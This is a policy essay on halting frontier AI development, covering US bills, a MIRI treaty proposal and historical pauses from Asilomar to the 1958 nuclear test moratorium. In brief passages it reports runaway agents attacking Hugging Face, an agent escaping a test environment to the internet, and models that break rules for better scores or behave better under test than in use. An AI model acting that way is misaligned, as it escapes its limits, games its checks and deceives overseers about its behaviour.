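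Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the principles but asks how a law would enforce them. Amodei argues against a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz thinks this argument applies to a halt by America alone, and he would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant developer joined.

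The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go further. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. This resembles the fallback in the 2023 open letter, except that the pause would end when those rules take effect rather than after six months.

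The AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in July, is much narrower. According to an opinion piece in CyberScoop that opposes it, the federal cybersecurity agency could order labs to install a way to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. That could help stop runaway agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but it would not prevent anyone from training a better model.

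### A treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted the most detailed plan for an international halt. The United States and China would lead a group of countries in banning training runs above $10^{24}$ computing operations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers think GPT-4 required. People could keep using existing models. Governments would track AI chips and bring any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities that inspectors could monitor. The countries would also ban some research, because better algorithms could make small training runs dangerous.

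The halt would last until the world could develop superintelligence safely. MIRI's researchers accept that the treaty would mean giving up America's lead and some of AI's benefits, and would create some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think continuing the race would be worse.

Nobody could enforce such a treaty today. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told Canadian legislators that the world needed the ability to agree on, verify and enforce a halt, but that "we're not there yet", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Countries could start building that ability before agreeing to a halt. The think tank IFP recommends that America use its AI talks with China to prepare ways of checking compliance.

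### Washington and Beijing

President Trump opposes both a slowdown and binding rules. In June he signed an executive order creating a voluntary 30-day government review of the most advanced models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. The accord he signed with six technology companies on 29 September is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it and it does not require anyone to pause. Yet his administration cut off users' access to Fable that summer. Despite opposing regulation, it could still issue a sudden order after the next incident, particularly if officials see that incident as a threat to national security.

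Congress may become more willing to act. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November. A bill needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get them. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives would have to join them.

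Wiblin expects narrower measures to do better. Members of both parties don't want China to steal American models, so Congress might require labs to secure their weights before training more powerful models. Such a law could stop training at any lab that didn't meet the requirement, although its supporters would probably describe it as a security measure. Anthropic delayed pretraining partly because of security concerns.

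America and China have agreed to talk about AI, but as of early December neither seems to have announced any limit on training. After a September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides were due to hold another exchange by November. The incident channel could matter after a warning shot, since players in RAND's rogue AI war game wanted one like it.

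### The case against state halts

A government's mistake applies to everyone. If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is right, Commerce took a product away from hundreds of millions of people because of a weakness that other models shared. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases. Outsiders can't easily judge the dispute, because Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence.

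Some false alarms would still be worth accepting. To use invented numbers, suppose a six-month halt costs the public $300 billion in lost benefits and a catastrophe would cost $30 trillion. The halt is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. A lab that would lose $60 billion from the halt, and at most its own value of $1 trillion in a catastrophe, would need a reduction of more than six points. A government could therefore reasonably stop work that a lab would reasonably continue, even if they agreed about the danger. In practice, officials would have to guess at all of these figures.

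Officials can also abuse the power. Commerce singled out a company that was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. In his June proposal, Amodei called for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei explained in his November essay how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it. Le Pogam also shares the suspicion that the leading labs would use regulation to shut out competitors.

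Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI worries about the labs' influence because, he says, the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophe was imminent. If Congress writes a bill based on Amodei's principles, Anthropic's response will show whether Bullock is right to distrust the company.

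A halt might also last longer than anyone intended. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, Congress would have to pass comprehensive rules before development could resume, so a deadlocked Congress could extend the halt by doing nothing. MIRI's treaty would last until superintelligence was safe to build, and experts may never agree on when that is. A law could instead make the halt expire unless legislators renewed it, but the labs would then have a reason to lobby against renewal and to prepare large training runs for the day the halt ended.

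Foreign developers can also gain during a domestic halt. Critics of the Fable order said it gave Chinese companies time to catch up, even though it affected only two models for less than three weeks.

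## What happened when scientists and companies stopped of their own accord?

People in other fields have halted risky or contested work without a government order. Biologists did so in 1974 and 2012, developers of self-driving cars in 2018, and sellers of face recognition software in 2020. The biologists competed mainly for discoveries, while the companies competed for customers, as the AI labs do.

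### Gene splicing, 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University combined DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer with DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The obvious next step was to put the combined DNA into living bacteria, but Berg held off after a colleague, Robert Pollack, warned him that it could be dangerous.

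This unilateral pause did not stop anyone else. By 1974 some scientists were planning exactly the kind of experiment that Berg had given up and were asking for the materials to do it, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*. "I was really shocked," Berg told the magazine.

Berg and ten colleagues then asked scientists around the world to put off two types of experiment, in a letter to *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). One type gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a bacterium. For a third type, which added animal DNA to bacteria, they asked only for caution. Grace (2015) explains in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for MIRI, that they kept the list short partly so that other scientists would accept it.

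The letter set no end date for the halt, which was to last until scientists had assessed the hazards or found a way to contain them. About seven months later, in February 1975, some 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and most agreed that the research should go ahead under strict safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the American work, turned their recommendations into formal guidelines in July 1976, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

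Nobody seems to have broken the moratorium, although many scientists objected to it. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, says it was "universally observed", but he was not a neutral witness, and no one inspected the laboratories. The Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, says members of its friendly delegation to Asilomar took part in the programme. That does not show that Soviet scientists ran the forbidden experiments during those seven months, but Berg would have had no way of knowing if they had.

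The first well-known breach came in 1977, after the NIH rules had replaced the moratorium. Researchers at the University of California put the rat insulin gene into bacteria not yet certified for such work. They said they destroyed the material when they realised their mistake, then repeated the experiment with approved bacteria. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were asking how the group had finished so quickly under the rules, since a Harvard group was taking much longer over similar experiments. The work could lead to a new way to make insulin for diabetics, so the researchers had more reason to hurry than most scientists did in 1974.

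The moratorium resembles the AI case in some ways. The people doing the work raised the alarm themselves, before anyone was hurt. They also tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were dangerous. Pollack, who had challenged Berg, admitted that he too would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at risk. After an accident at a rival, an AI lab could easily make the same mistake and assume its own work was safe.

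But recombinant DNA was a small field, its leaders knew one another, and little money was at stake in 1974. The threat of losing NIH funding helped enforce the later guidelines, although scientists had observed the moratorium without it. They also feared that politicians would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. At Asilomar, a law professor's talk on who would be liable for an accident frightened many participants, who agreed on recommendations the next day.

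Berg doubted that the same approach would work on questions "beset with economic self-interest". Financial interests were already more involved than most people at Asilomar realised. Cobb writes that a few weeks before the conference, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly sought to patent a key technique. Had this come out, the scientists' offer to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich. By the late 1970s, historian of science Yi (2025) argues, disputes over patents and scientific competition were increasingly overshadowing worries about safety.

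Commercial interests sometimes favored caution, however. Companies were free to ignore the NIH guidelines, but Grace found that they followed them more rigorously than most universities did. They had more money to spend on safety and strong reasons to avoid an accident. But they could continue their research under the guidelines, so complying was a much smaller sacrifice than halting would have been.

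### Bird flu, 2012

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets. Researchers use ferrets to study how flu might spread between people. In December the American government asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to leave out details that would let others repeat the work, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). The modified viruses had not escaped or made anyone ill, so scientists were responding to a public dispute about what might happen.

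Thirty-nine researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on 20 January 2012, according to Bio-IT World's *Flu Researchers Voluntarily Pause* (2012). They agreed to stop work that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, including experiments with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. Other flu research continued, and both journals published the disputed papers during the pause. The scientists knew that officials were watching. The chair of the American government's biosecurity advisory board had promoted the idea of a pause together with Fouchier and Kawaoka, CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reported.

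No laboratory seems to have openly continued the research during the pause. It lasted 369 days, about six times as long as planned, because governments needed time to review their safety rules. Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues declared the pause over on 23 January 2013 in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*. They said that some countries had met its aims and others were close. But they told scientists in the United States, and those elsewhere with American funding, to wait until the US government had decided on its conditions for the research.

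Some researchers therefore had to wait while their competitors restarted. They had little choice because they needed money from the American government, which later paused funding for such work. A frontier lab that depends on investors and customers has no funder that can make it wait in this way.

The scientists who wanted to resume also set the aims of the pause and judged when they had met them. One aim was to explain the benefits of their research to the public. KFF, an American health policy organisation, reported that Kawaoka argued in a *Nature* commentary during the pause that it would be "irresponsible" not to continue the work. An AI lab could likewise halt a project while campaigning to restart it. If the lab's nearest rival was only three months behind, a year's delay would harm it far more than it harmed most virologists.

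### Self-driving cars, 2018

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Of the four cases, this is the closest to an incident at one AI lab that leaves its rivals to decide whether to stop, because Uber's competitors were testing similar technology on public roads, some of them in the same state.

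After Herzberg's death, Uber halted its tests across North America. It had done the same a year earlier, after another driver hit one of its cars in Arizona, but had resumed two days later, according to Fortune (2018). This time the halt was soon no longer entirely voluntary, because eight days after the death Arizona's governor, who had previously welcomed self-driving cars, suspended Uber's permission to test there, according to Korosec (2018). Uber also told California that it would not renew its permit, which was due to expire at the end of March, according to Autoblog (2018). Uber returned to public roads that December, in Pittsburgh, after Pennsylvania's transport department gave it permission.

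Uber's competitors responded in different ways:

- Toyota paused its self-driving tests on American public roads within days, saying that the crash might have an emotional effect on its test drivers.
- Nvidia, which makes chips for self-driving cars, suspended its own road tests worldwide about a week after the crash.
- nuTonomy, a start-up, stopped in Boston because the city asked it to, and soon had permission to resume.
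- Hyundai said that it would be more cautious.
- Waymo, a sister company of Google, carried on. In the week that Nvidia stopped, it announced that it would add up to 20,000 cars to its fleet, according to The Drive's *Nvidia Suspends Self-Driving Car Tests in Response to Uber Crash*.

Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, kept testing too. California alone had given testing permits to about 50 companies. If only two or three of Uber's competitors paused, that was about one in twenty, although many permit holders did little driving.

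All these companies had seen the same accident, so its severity cannot explain why only some stopped. Their ties to Uber may be part of the reason. Uber was one of Nvidia's most important customers in the car industry and used Nvidia's computers in its test cars, according to Carscoops. Toyota had invested in Uber. If Nvidia's or Toyota's engineers suspected that the fault lay in something they shared with Uber, or if their customers might suspect it, they had a reason to stop that Waymo lacked.

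Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said publicly that he was confident his company's cars could have handled the situation. He was taking the position of a lab that blames its rival's carelessness, and in the two-lab game such a lab continues. Continuing after a competitor's accident is not necessarily reckless, and Krafcik may well have been right. American investigators later found that Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the computer was driving.

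Nvidia also halted only part of its self-driving work. Computerworld reported that its staff kept driving cars by hand to collect data. TechRadar reported that in the same week Nvidia announced a system for testing self-driving software in simulation. Its engineers could therefore keep improving the technology while its test cars stayed off the road, much as Anthropic continued smaller-scale research while it delayed pretraining.

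Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% on 27 March, the day news of the suspension broke, which cut its market value by more than $11 billion, according to Silicon Republic. The American technology market fell by about 3% that day. Nvidia would have lost roughly $4 billion if its shares had only matched the market, so perhaps $7 billion of the fall was specific to Nvidia. But investors may have been worried that the crash would reduce demand for its chips, rather than objecting to the pause. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected investment in self-driving cars to rise after the accident, Autoblog reported.

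Toyota and Nvidia both described their halts as temporary, but neither seems to have published criteria for resuming. Both later resumed testing on public roads, with far less publicity than when they stopped. Waymo opened a paid taxi service near Phoenix in December 2018, the same month Uber resumed testing. Waymo was already ahead of Uber before the crash, so it is unclear how much Uber's halt added to that lead.

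The race to build self-driving cars was fairly similar to the AI race. Several well-funded companies were developing the same technology, largely with private money, and each had to judge whether a competitor's accident revealed a fault of its own. But a self-driving car can usually kill only a few people at a time. Waymo would lose customers if the public turned against the whole industry, but an Uber car could not destroy Waymo. Waymo's loss $L$ in the two-lab game was therefore much smaller than an AI lab's would be in a catastrophe, so Waymo had less reason to stop.

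Road tests are also easy to see, unlike pretraining, and companies often need a state's permission to run them. Arizona could suspend Uber's tests with a letter because it controlled access to the roads, whereas no American state has that kind of control over access to a data centre.

### Police face recognition, 2020

In June 2020 three large technology companies stopped or restricted their sales of face recognition software within four days. On 8 June IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition software. On 10 June Amazon barred police from using its system, Rekognition, for a year. SiliconANGLE's *AWS bans police from using its facial recognition technology for a year* (2020) reported that Microsoft followed the next morning, promising not to sell the technology to American police until there was a national law. The companies do not seem to have agreed on this beforehand.

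The trigger was the nationwide protests over racism and policing, rather than a failure of the technology. The protests followed a Minneapolis police officer's murder of George Floyd on 25 May, and Amazon acted while they were under way, Vanian (2020) reported in *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*. Researchers had already shown that such software made more mistakes with darker-skinned people. According to PBS, Amazon had publicly attacked the methods of one of those researchers, Joy Buolamwini, the year before. Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* adds that civil society groups and investors had pressed the company for years to stop. The technical evidence had not changed much by June, but ignoring it had become riskier for Amazon.

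Warnings about AI could build up in the same way. Labs might ignore worrying test results for years, then respond to all of them within days when some other event makes the public angry. The event that sets off a pause might then be a poor guide to the danger that justifies it.

Peer pressure seems to have helped as well. Once IBM and Amazon had acted, campaigners could single out Microsoft as the large company that had not. When Amazon made its announcement, Buolamwini told reporters that "Microsoft also needs to take a stand", according to OPB's *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*. Microsoft announced its promise the next day. Altman was even quicker to match Amodei's offer to admit outside evaluators.

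However, the three companies gave up very little. PBS reported that a researcher searching public records had found only two American agencies using or testing Rekognition, and that one of them, the Orlando police, had already decided against it. Groups using the software to find missing or sexually exploited children kept their access, according to DW's *Amazon bans police use of facial recognition tech* (2020). Microsoft said that it was not selling face recognition to American police, so it was only promising not to start. In the two-lab game, the value of the lead, $v$, was close to zero for these companies. They may even have expected to gain from stopping, since the bad publicity probably cost them more than the sales were worth.

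The companies that depended on this market for income, including Japan's NEC, France's Idemia and the American start-up Clearview AI, continued to supply police forces. Clearview had built a search engine for faces from billions of photographs on the internet. Later that summer it claimed that more than 2,400 American police agencies were using its software. Officers who wanted face recognition could still get it, and Clearview may have gained some customers from the three withdrawals.

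The promises lasted longer than the companies had suggested, though with some disputes about what they covered:

- *Amazon* said that it hoped a year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules", as Axios' *Amazon to halt police use of its facial recognition technology for one year* (2020) reported. Congress did not act, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the ban until further notice. In 2024 journalists found an FBI project using Rekognition in a government list of AI systems. Amazon replied that the software could do many things besides comparing faces, and that nothing in the list showed a breach of its ban.
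- *Microsoft* tied its promise to a national law, which Congress still does not seem to have passed. In 2024 it also barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition.
- *IBM* had told Congress that it opposed using such software for "mass surveillance, racial profiling, violations of basic human rights and freedoms", according to Democracy Now!'s *Amazon Halts Police Use of Facial Recognition Software for One Year* (2020). In 2023 journalists reported that it had signed a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometric system for the British government that would include matching faces. IBM said that this was consistent with its promise, because it no longer offered *general-purpose* face recognition.

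IBM's explanation relied on one adjective. Meta's promise to stop developing models that "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack could lead to a similar argument.

Amazon and Microsoft could wait for Congress because they were losing little by it. An AI lab that made the same promise about pretraining would have to give up its main business until Congress passed a law. It would probably pause until a set date instead, or abandon the promise once waiting became expensive.

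### Four pauses and the warnings without one

The table compares conditions in the four cases with those in the AI race.

| | Who was competing | Money at stake | Dependence on public funds | Ease of hiding the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small group of scientists | Little in 1974, much more by the late 1970s | High | Easy in a private laboratory |
| Bird flu | A few dozen specialists | Little | High | Fairly easy until publication |
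| Self-driving cars | Dozens of companies | Billions of dollars in investment | Low | Hard on public roads, easy in simulation |
| Police face recognition | A few giants and many specialist firms | Little for the giants, nearly everything for some specialists | Low, though police forces were the customers | Fairly hard, because of public records |
| Frontier AI | About ten leading companies | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Low | Easy for training, hard for releases |

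There are few enough frontier labs for a joint pause. But in the two cases where everyone seems to have stopped, public funding was high and little money was at stake. In both commercial cases, some competitors carried on.

The four cases can't show how often a warning leads to a pause, because they are well known for the pauses that followed. If there had been eight comparable warnings across other fields, four pauses would be a rate of 50%, but if there had been 80, the rate would be 5%. Nobody seems to have counted the warnings that people ignored, and it would be hard to decide which ones to include. Even Grace, who studied Asilomar to learn about AI, treats it as a single data point.

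The pauses that become famous also tend to be the ones that lasted. Few people remember Uber's two-day halt in 2017. Someone who looked only at famous cases would therefore overestimate how long companies pause, as well as how often.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran into her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting how safe its cars were. Cruise then halted its driverless service nationwide.

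Waymo, which ran the same kind of service on the same streets, kept operating. In 2024 it opened its San Francisco service to everyone and began charging for rides in Los Angeles. That December, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. Cruise had also lost its regulators' trust and was costing GM a great deal of money, so the halt alone did not ruin it. But an AI executive deciding whether to pause could reasonably conclude from the two cases that a company that stops may fall behind while a rival that continues expands.

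Comparing companies that faced the same event avoids some of the selection problem. Toyota, Nvidia, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped something that was a sideline for them. Waymo, Cruise and Clearview would have had to stop their main business, and none did so because of an event elsewhere. But several large carmakers seem to have kept testing after the Uber crash even though self-driving was a sideline for them too, so having little to lose may make a pause possible without being enough to cause one.

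This pattern suggests that Google and Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising, would pause more readily than OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic's pretraining delay does not fit it, but Amodei denied that an incident had prompted the delay, so it is not a clear case of a company stopping its main business because of a competitor's accident. None of the four older cases is one either.

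## What happened when governments ordered or agreed a halt?

Less than two years after virologists ended their voluntary pause on bird flu research, the American government stopped funding much of the same work. That order, three other government orders, and one halt agreed by rival states show what changes when the people doing the work no longer decide when to resume.

### Virus research, 2014

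In 2014 US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and a bird flu virus. The mishaps made officials reconsider whether to fund experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although neither involved such gain-of-function research. On 17 October the U.S. government (2014) paused new federal funding for work likely to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful to mammals or easier to spread between them through the air.

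The pause needed no new law because the government was only deciding how to spend its own money. For the same reason, the government could only ask privately funded scientists to join. According to a U.S. government question-and-answer document (2014), work under existing contracts had stopped, but the pause was voluntary for scientists with existing federal grants.

Some researchers thought the order covered too much. One flu scientist said she had been told to stop projects that included tracking circulating viruses, according to GBH's *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014). Agency heads could exempt urgent work, and often did. National Institutes of Health (NIH) director Francis Collins later said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that 10 of them eventually got funding through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium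 on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

Officials also had to decide which experiments the pause covered, and they relied on the scientists to describe those experiments. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, had an NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses and passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In May 2016 NIH officials told EcoHealth that the pause might cover this work. EcoHealth replied that its viruses were very unlikely to be dangerous. In July the officials accepted this, on condition that EcoHealth stop and report at once if a modified virus grew much faster than expected.

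According to HHS Office of Inspector General's *NIH and EcoHealth Did Not Effectively Monitor Awards and Subawards*, NIH later concluded that an experiment in Wuhan had produced a virus whose growth exceeded that safeguard's limit of a tenfold increase. EcoHealth says it had already reported the result, but NIH disagrees. The progress report that alerted NIH arrived nearly two years late, and for most of that time nobody at NIH had asked for it. By then the pause was over, and NIH does not believe the experiment had any connection with COVID-19. But the episode shows that a halt can depend on the people it restricts to help decide which work it covers. A government that banned capabilities research would similarly have to ask AI labs about their experiments to determine which ones fell under the ban.

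The pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy on gain-of-function research. Officials allowed six months for expert advice and three for writing the policy. The advisers took 20 months, finishing in June 2016, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. The policy took another 18 months. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on 19 December 2017, 38 months after it began. Officials controlled the condition for ending the pause and faced no penalty for missing their own timetable.

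After the long review, Fouchier and Kawaoka, whose bird flu experiments had started the controversy, still planned to apply for funding for work they had been unable to do. Collins did not consider the new policy "a particularly significant change". But in July 2026 the Trump administration announced a ban on federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* notes that the ban still does not apply to privately funded research.

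### Deepwater drilling, 2010

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started an enormous oil spill. On 28 May the Interior Department suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months, under a law that lets it suspend offshore work that threatens serious harm to people or the environment.

The 2010 moratorium on deepwater drilling in the Gulf is the clearest of the five cases in which an accident at one company stopped its competitors. At least 19 other companies were operating deepwater rigs there, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's ruling in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010). The Interior Department's report recommended an immediate halt at 33 wells. Even a driller confident in its own safety record, as Waymo was after the Uber crash, had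 to stop.

Hornbeck, which supplied ships to the drillers, sued on 7 June. Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium on 22 June, 25 days after it began. He found that the department had failed to explain why it needed such a broad halt, though he did not deny that it could suspend drilling. The department had also misdescribed its evidence. It wrote in its report that seven experts had reviewed its recommendations, but five of them, along with three other experts, said publicly that they did not support a blanket six-month moratorium. The draft they had seen proposed stopping only exploratory wells in more than 1,000 feet of water, whereas the final order applied from 500 feet.

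Oil was still pouring into the Gulf when Feldman ruled. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge's Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) argued that he had ignored the emergency and paid little attention to Congress's wish that dangerous offshore work should stop.

On 8 July an appeals court refused to restore the moratorium. Four days later the department got around the order against it by issuing another, with a fuller explanation. The companies complained that it was nearly identical to the first. Feldman held the department in contempt and awarded Hornbeck $530,000 in fees and costs, Courthouse News reported. In April 2013 the appeals court overturned the contempt finding by two votes to one, according to Winston & Strawn's *Hornbeck Offshore Services Decision* (2013).

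The department lifted the second moratorium on 12 October 2010, about seven weeks early, after writing new safety rules. But companies still needed permits under those rules, and the department did not approve a new deepwater well of the kind it had banned until the end of February 2011. Some companies therefore waited nine months, although the official halt lasted four and a half.

A government that wanted to stop AI training after an accident could face the same problem as the Interior Department. It would have to act quickly, perhaps before anyone understood the cause, and then defend the breadth of the order in court. The drilling case suggests that a judge might block a hasty order within weeks, but that the government could replace it almost as fast if it had the legal power.

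### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2019

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018. Regulators warned pilots about the model but let it keep flying. On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, bringing the combined death toll to 346.

China grounded the aircraft the next day, and Indonesia soon followed. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union acted on 12 March. The United States was among the last to act, on 13 March, a few hours after Canada. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the MAX as safe, said it acted because satellite data showed "the possibility of a shared cause" for the two crashes, according to Hiiraan Online's *FAA lifts ban on Boeing 737 Max after deadly crashes*.

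The FAA may have wanted better evidence than the other regulators did. But grounding the MAX also meant admitting that it might have made a mistake, and the plane was an important American product. Later investigations criticised the FAA's oversight of Boeing. Officials in Washington might hesitate for similar reasons after an accident at an American AI lab. Foreign governments could act sooner, as they did with the MAX, but only within their own markets.

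The FAA's emergency order applied to two versions of one aircraft. Boeing's main competitor, Airbus, had no reason to stop, and in 2019 it delivered more than twice as many airliners as Boeing did. The order banned flights but not manufacturing, so Boeing kept building the MAX until January 2020. By the end of the ban it had about 450 finished aircraft it had been unable to deliver, according to Business Traveler's *FAA Lifts Ban on 737 Max* (2020). This backlog gave Boeing a strong financial reason to satisfy the regulator.

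The FAA set no end date for its ban on the 737 MAX. It lifted the ban on 18 November 2020, after 20 months, the longest grounding of a jetliner in American history (Levin, 2020). Investigators had traced both crashes to an automatic flight control feature, and Boeing had changed it. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) required airlines to correct each aircraft before it flew again, retrain pilots and carry out maintenance.

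These conditions worked because they dealt with a known fault and because Boeing did not decide whether it had met them. Foreign authorities also reviewed the changes and made their own decisions. The European Union let the MAX return in January 2021. In China, the first country to ground it, regular passenger flights did not resume until January 2023.

A government could set similar conditions for an AI lab whose test environment had let an agent reach the internet. The lab would repair the environment, and outsiders would try to break out of it. If the model tended to break rules to get a better score, nobody could find and replace one faulty part. The regulator would have to decide how much good behaviour in tests was enough, and a model might behave better in tests than in use.

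### German reactors, 2011

The meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan began on 11 March 2011. Five days later Germany's environment ministry told state officials to shut the country's seven oldest reactors for at least three months, according to Energy Transition's *EnBW* (2016). The order also covered an eighth reactor already out of service. World Nuclear News' *RWE appeals against German moratorium* put the value of the lost electricity at more than €1 billion.

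The German government's legal case was weakened because nothing had gone wrong at the German plants. A state that stopped lab B because of an accident at lab A would be in the same position. The government relied on a part of the Atomic Act that lets the authorities close a plant when they suspect danger, but parliament had extended the reactors' working lives a few months earlier. Joachim Wieland, a law professor, argued that only parliament could now change that, DW reported.

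The electricity company RWE sued over the order to close its reactors at Biblis. Its rival E.ON had decided not to sue, according to AFP's *RWE to challenge German nuclear shutdown order* (2011). A court in the state of Hesse ruled that the Biblis order was unlawful, and Germany's highest administrative court upheld that ruling in January 2014, according to Power Magazine's *Forced Closure of Nuclear Plant Is Unlawful, German Supreme Court Rules*.

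RWE's victory did not reopen the plant. When the three-month moratorium ended on 15 June 2011, the government had already announced that it would phase out nuclear power, and DW's *Moratorium over* (2011) reported that the reactors would probably never restart. Parliament wrote the phase-out into law that summer. The last three German reactors closed in April 2023.

Germany's moratorium is weak evidence that temporary halts tend to become permanent, because the country already had a plan to close its reactors before parliament extended their lives in 2010. After Fukushima, Germany returned to the earlier policy and sped it up. The moratorium may still have helped make the closures permanent, since the government could keep the oldest plants shut without ordering a new closure.

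The case also gives companies a reason to challenge even a short halt in court. EnBW, which was partly state-owned, obeyed without going to court and later asked for €261 million in compensation. In 2016 a court rejected the claim because the company had not immediately used every legal means to prevent the damage, according to World Nuclear News' *German court rejects EnBW's nuclear compensation claim*. An AI lab's lawyers might therefore advise it to challenge a moratorium immediately, even if its executives privately welcomed the order.

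### Nuclear tests, 1958

No government could order the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to stop testing nuclear weapons. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop on its own and called on the other two to join it. It had finished its largest series of tests only days before, so it gave up little at first by pausing. But the announcement put the US government under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive.

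When the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, the United States and Britain did not stop at once. Experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a system for detecting tests was technically feasible. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once treaty talks began. The Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn, but the talks opened at the end of October, and by early November all three countries had stopped.

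The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had no treaty, agreed inspections or penalties to enforce their halt in nuclear testing. The United States and Britain wanted inspectors, while the Soviet Union said that instruments outside its borders would be enough, according to ADST (2016). JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that Soviet leaders feared inspections could reveal how much they had exaggerated the number of weapons they could deliver. An AI lab that had exaggerated its progress to investors might have a similar reason to keep evaluators out.

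Each government also had to resist its own weapons experts. In 1959 the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission objected that the halt was holding back work on compact weapons with less fallout, Time reported. Eisenhower overruled them and extended the suspension by two months. The American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos still carried out secret experiments with nuclear yields too small for other countries to detect.

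France never joined the halt in nuclear testing. It exploded its first atomic bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and had tested three more by the end of April 1961. The Soviet Union complained that France was testing on behalf of its Western allies. A lab in a coordinated pause could similarly accuse its rivals of benefiting from research at a company that never joined.

On 1 September 1961, less than three weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. One of its explosions that October was the largest in history. Soviet scientists had almost certainly been preparing these tests while the moratorium was in force. President Kennedy ordered underground tests four days after the first Soviet test, and they began in mid-September. But the United States was not ready to resume atmospheric tests until April 1962.

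The moratorium had lasted about 34 months, nearly three times as long as Eisenhower first offered, which is respectable for a halt that nobody could enforce. But it did not protect either side if the other decided to leave. As in the two-lab game, a joint halt breaks down once a crisis makes the lead valuable enough.

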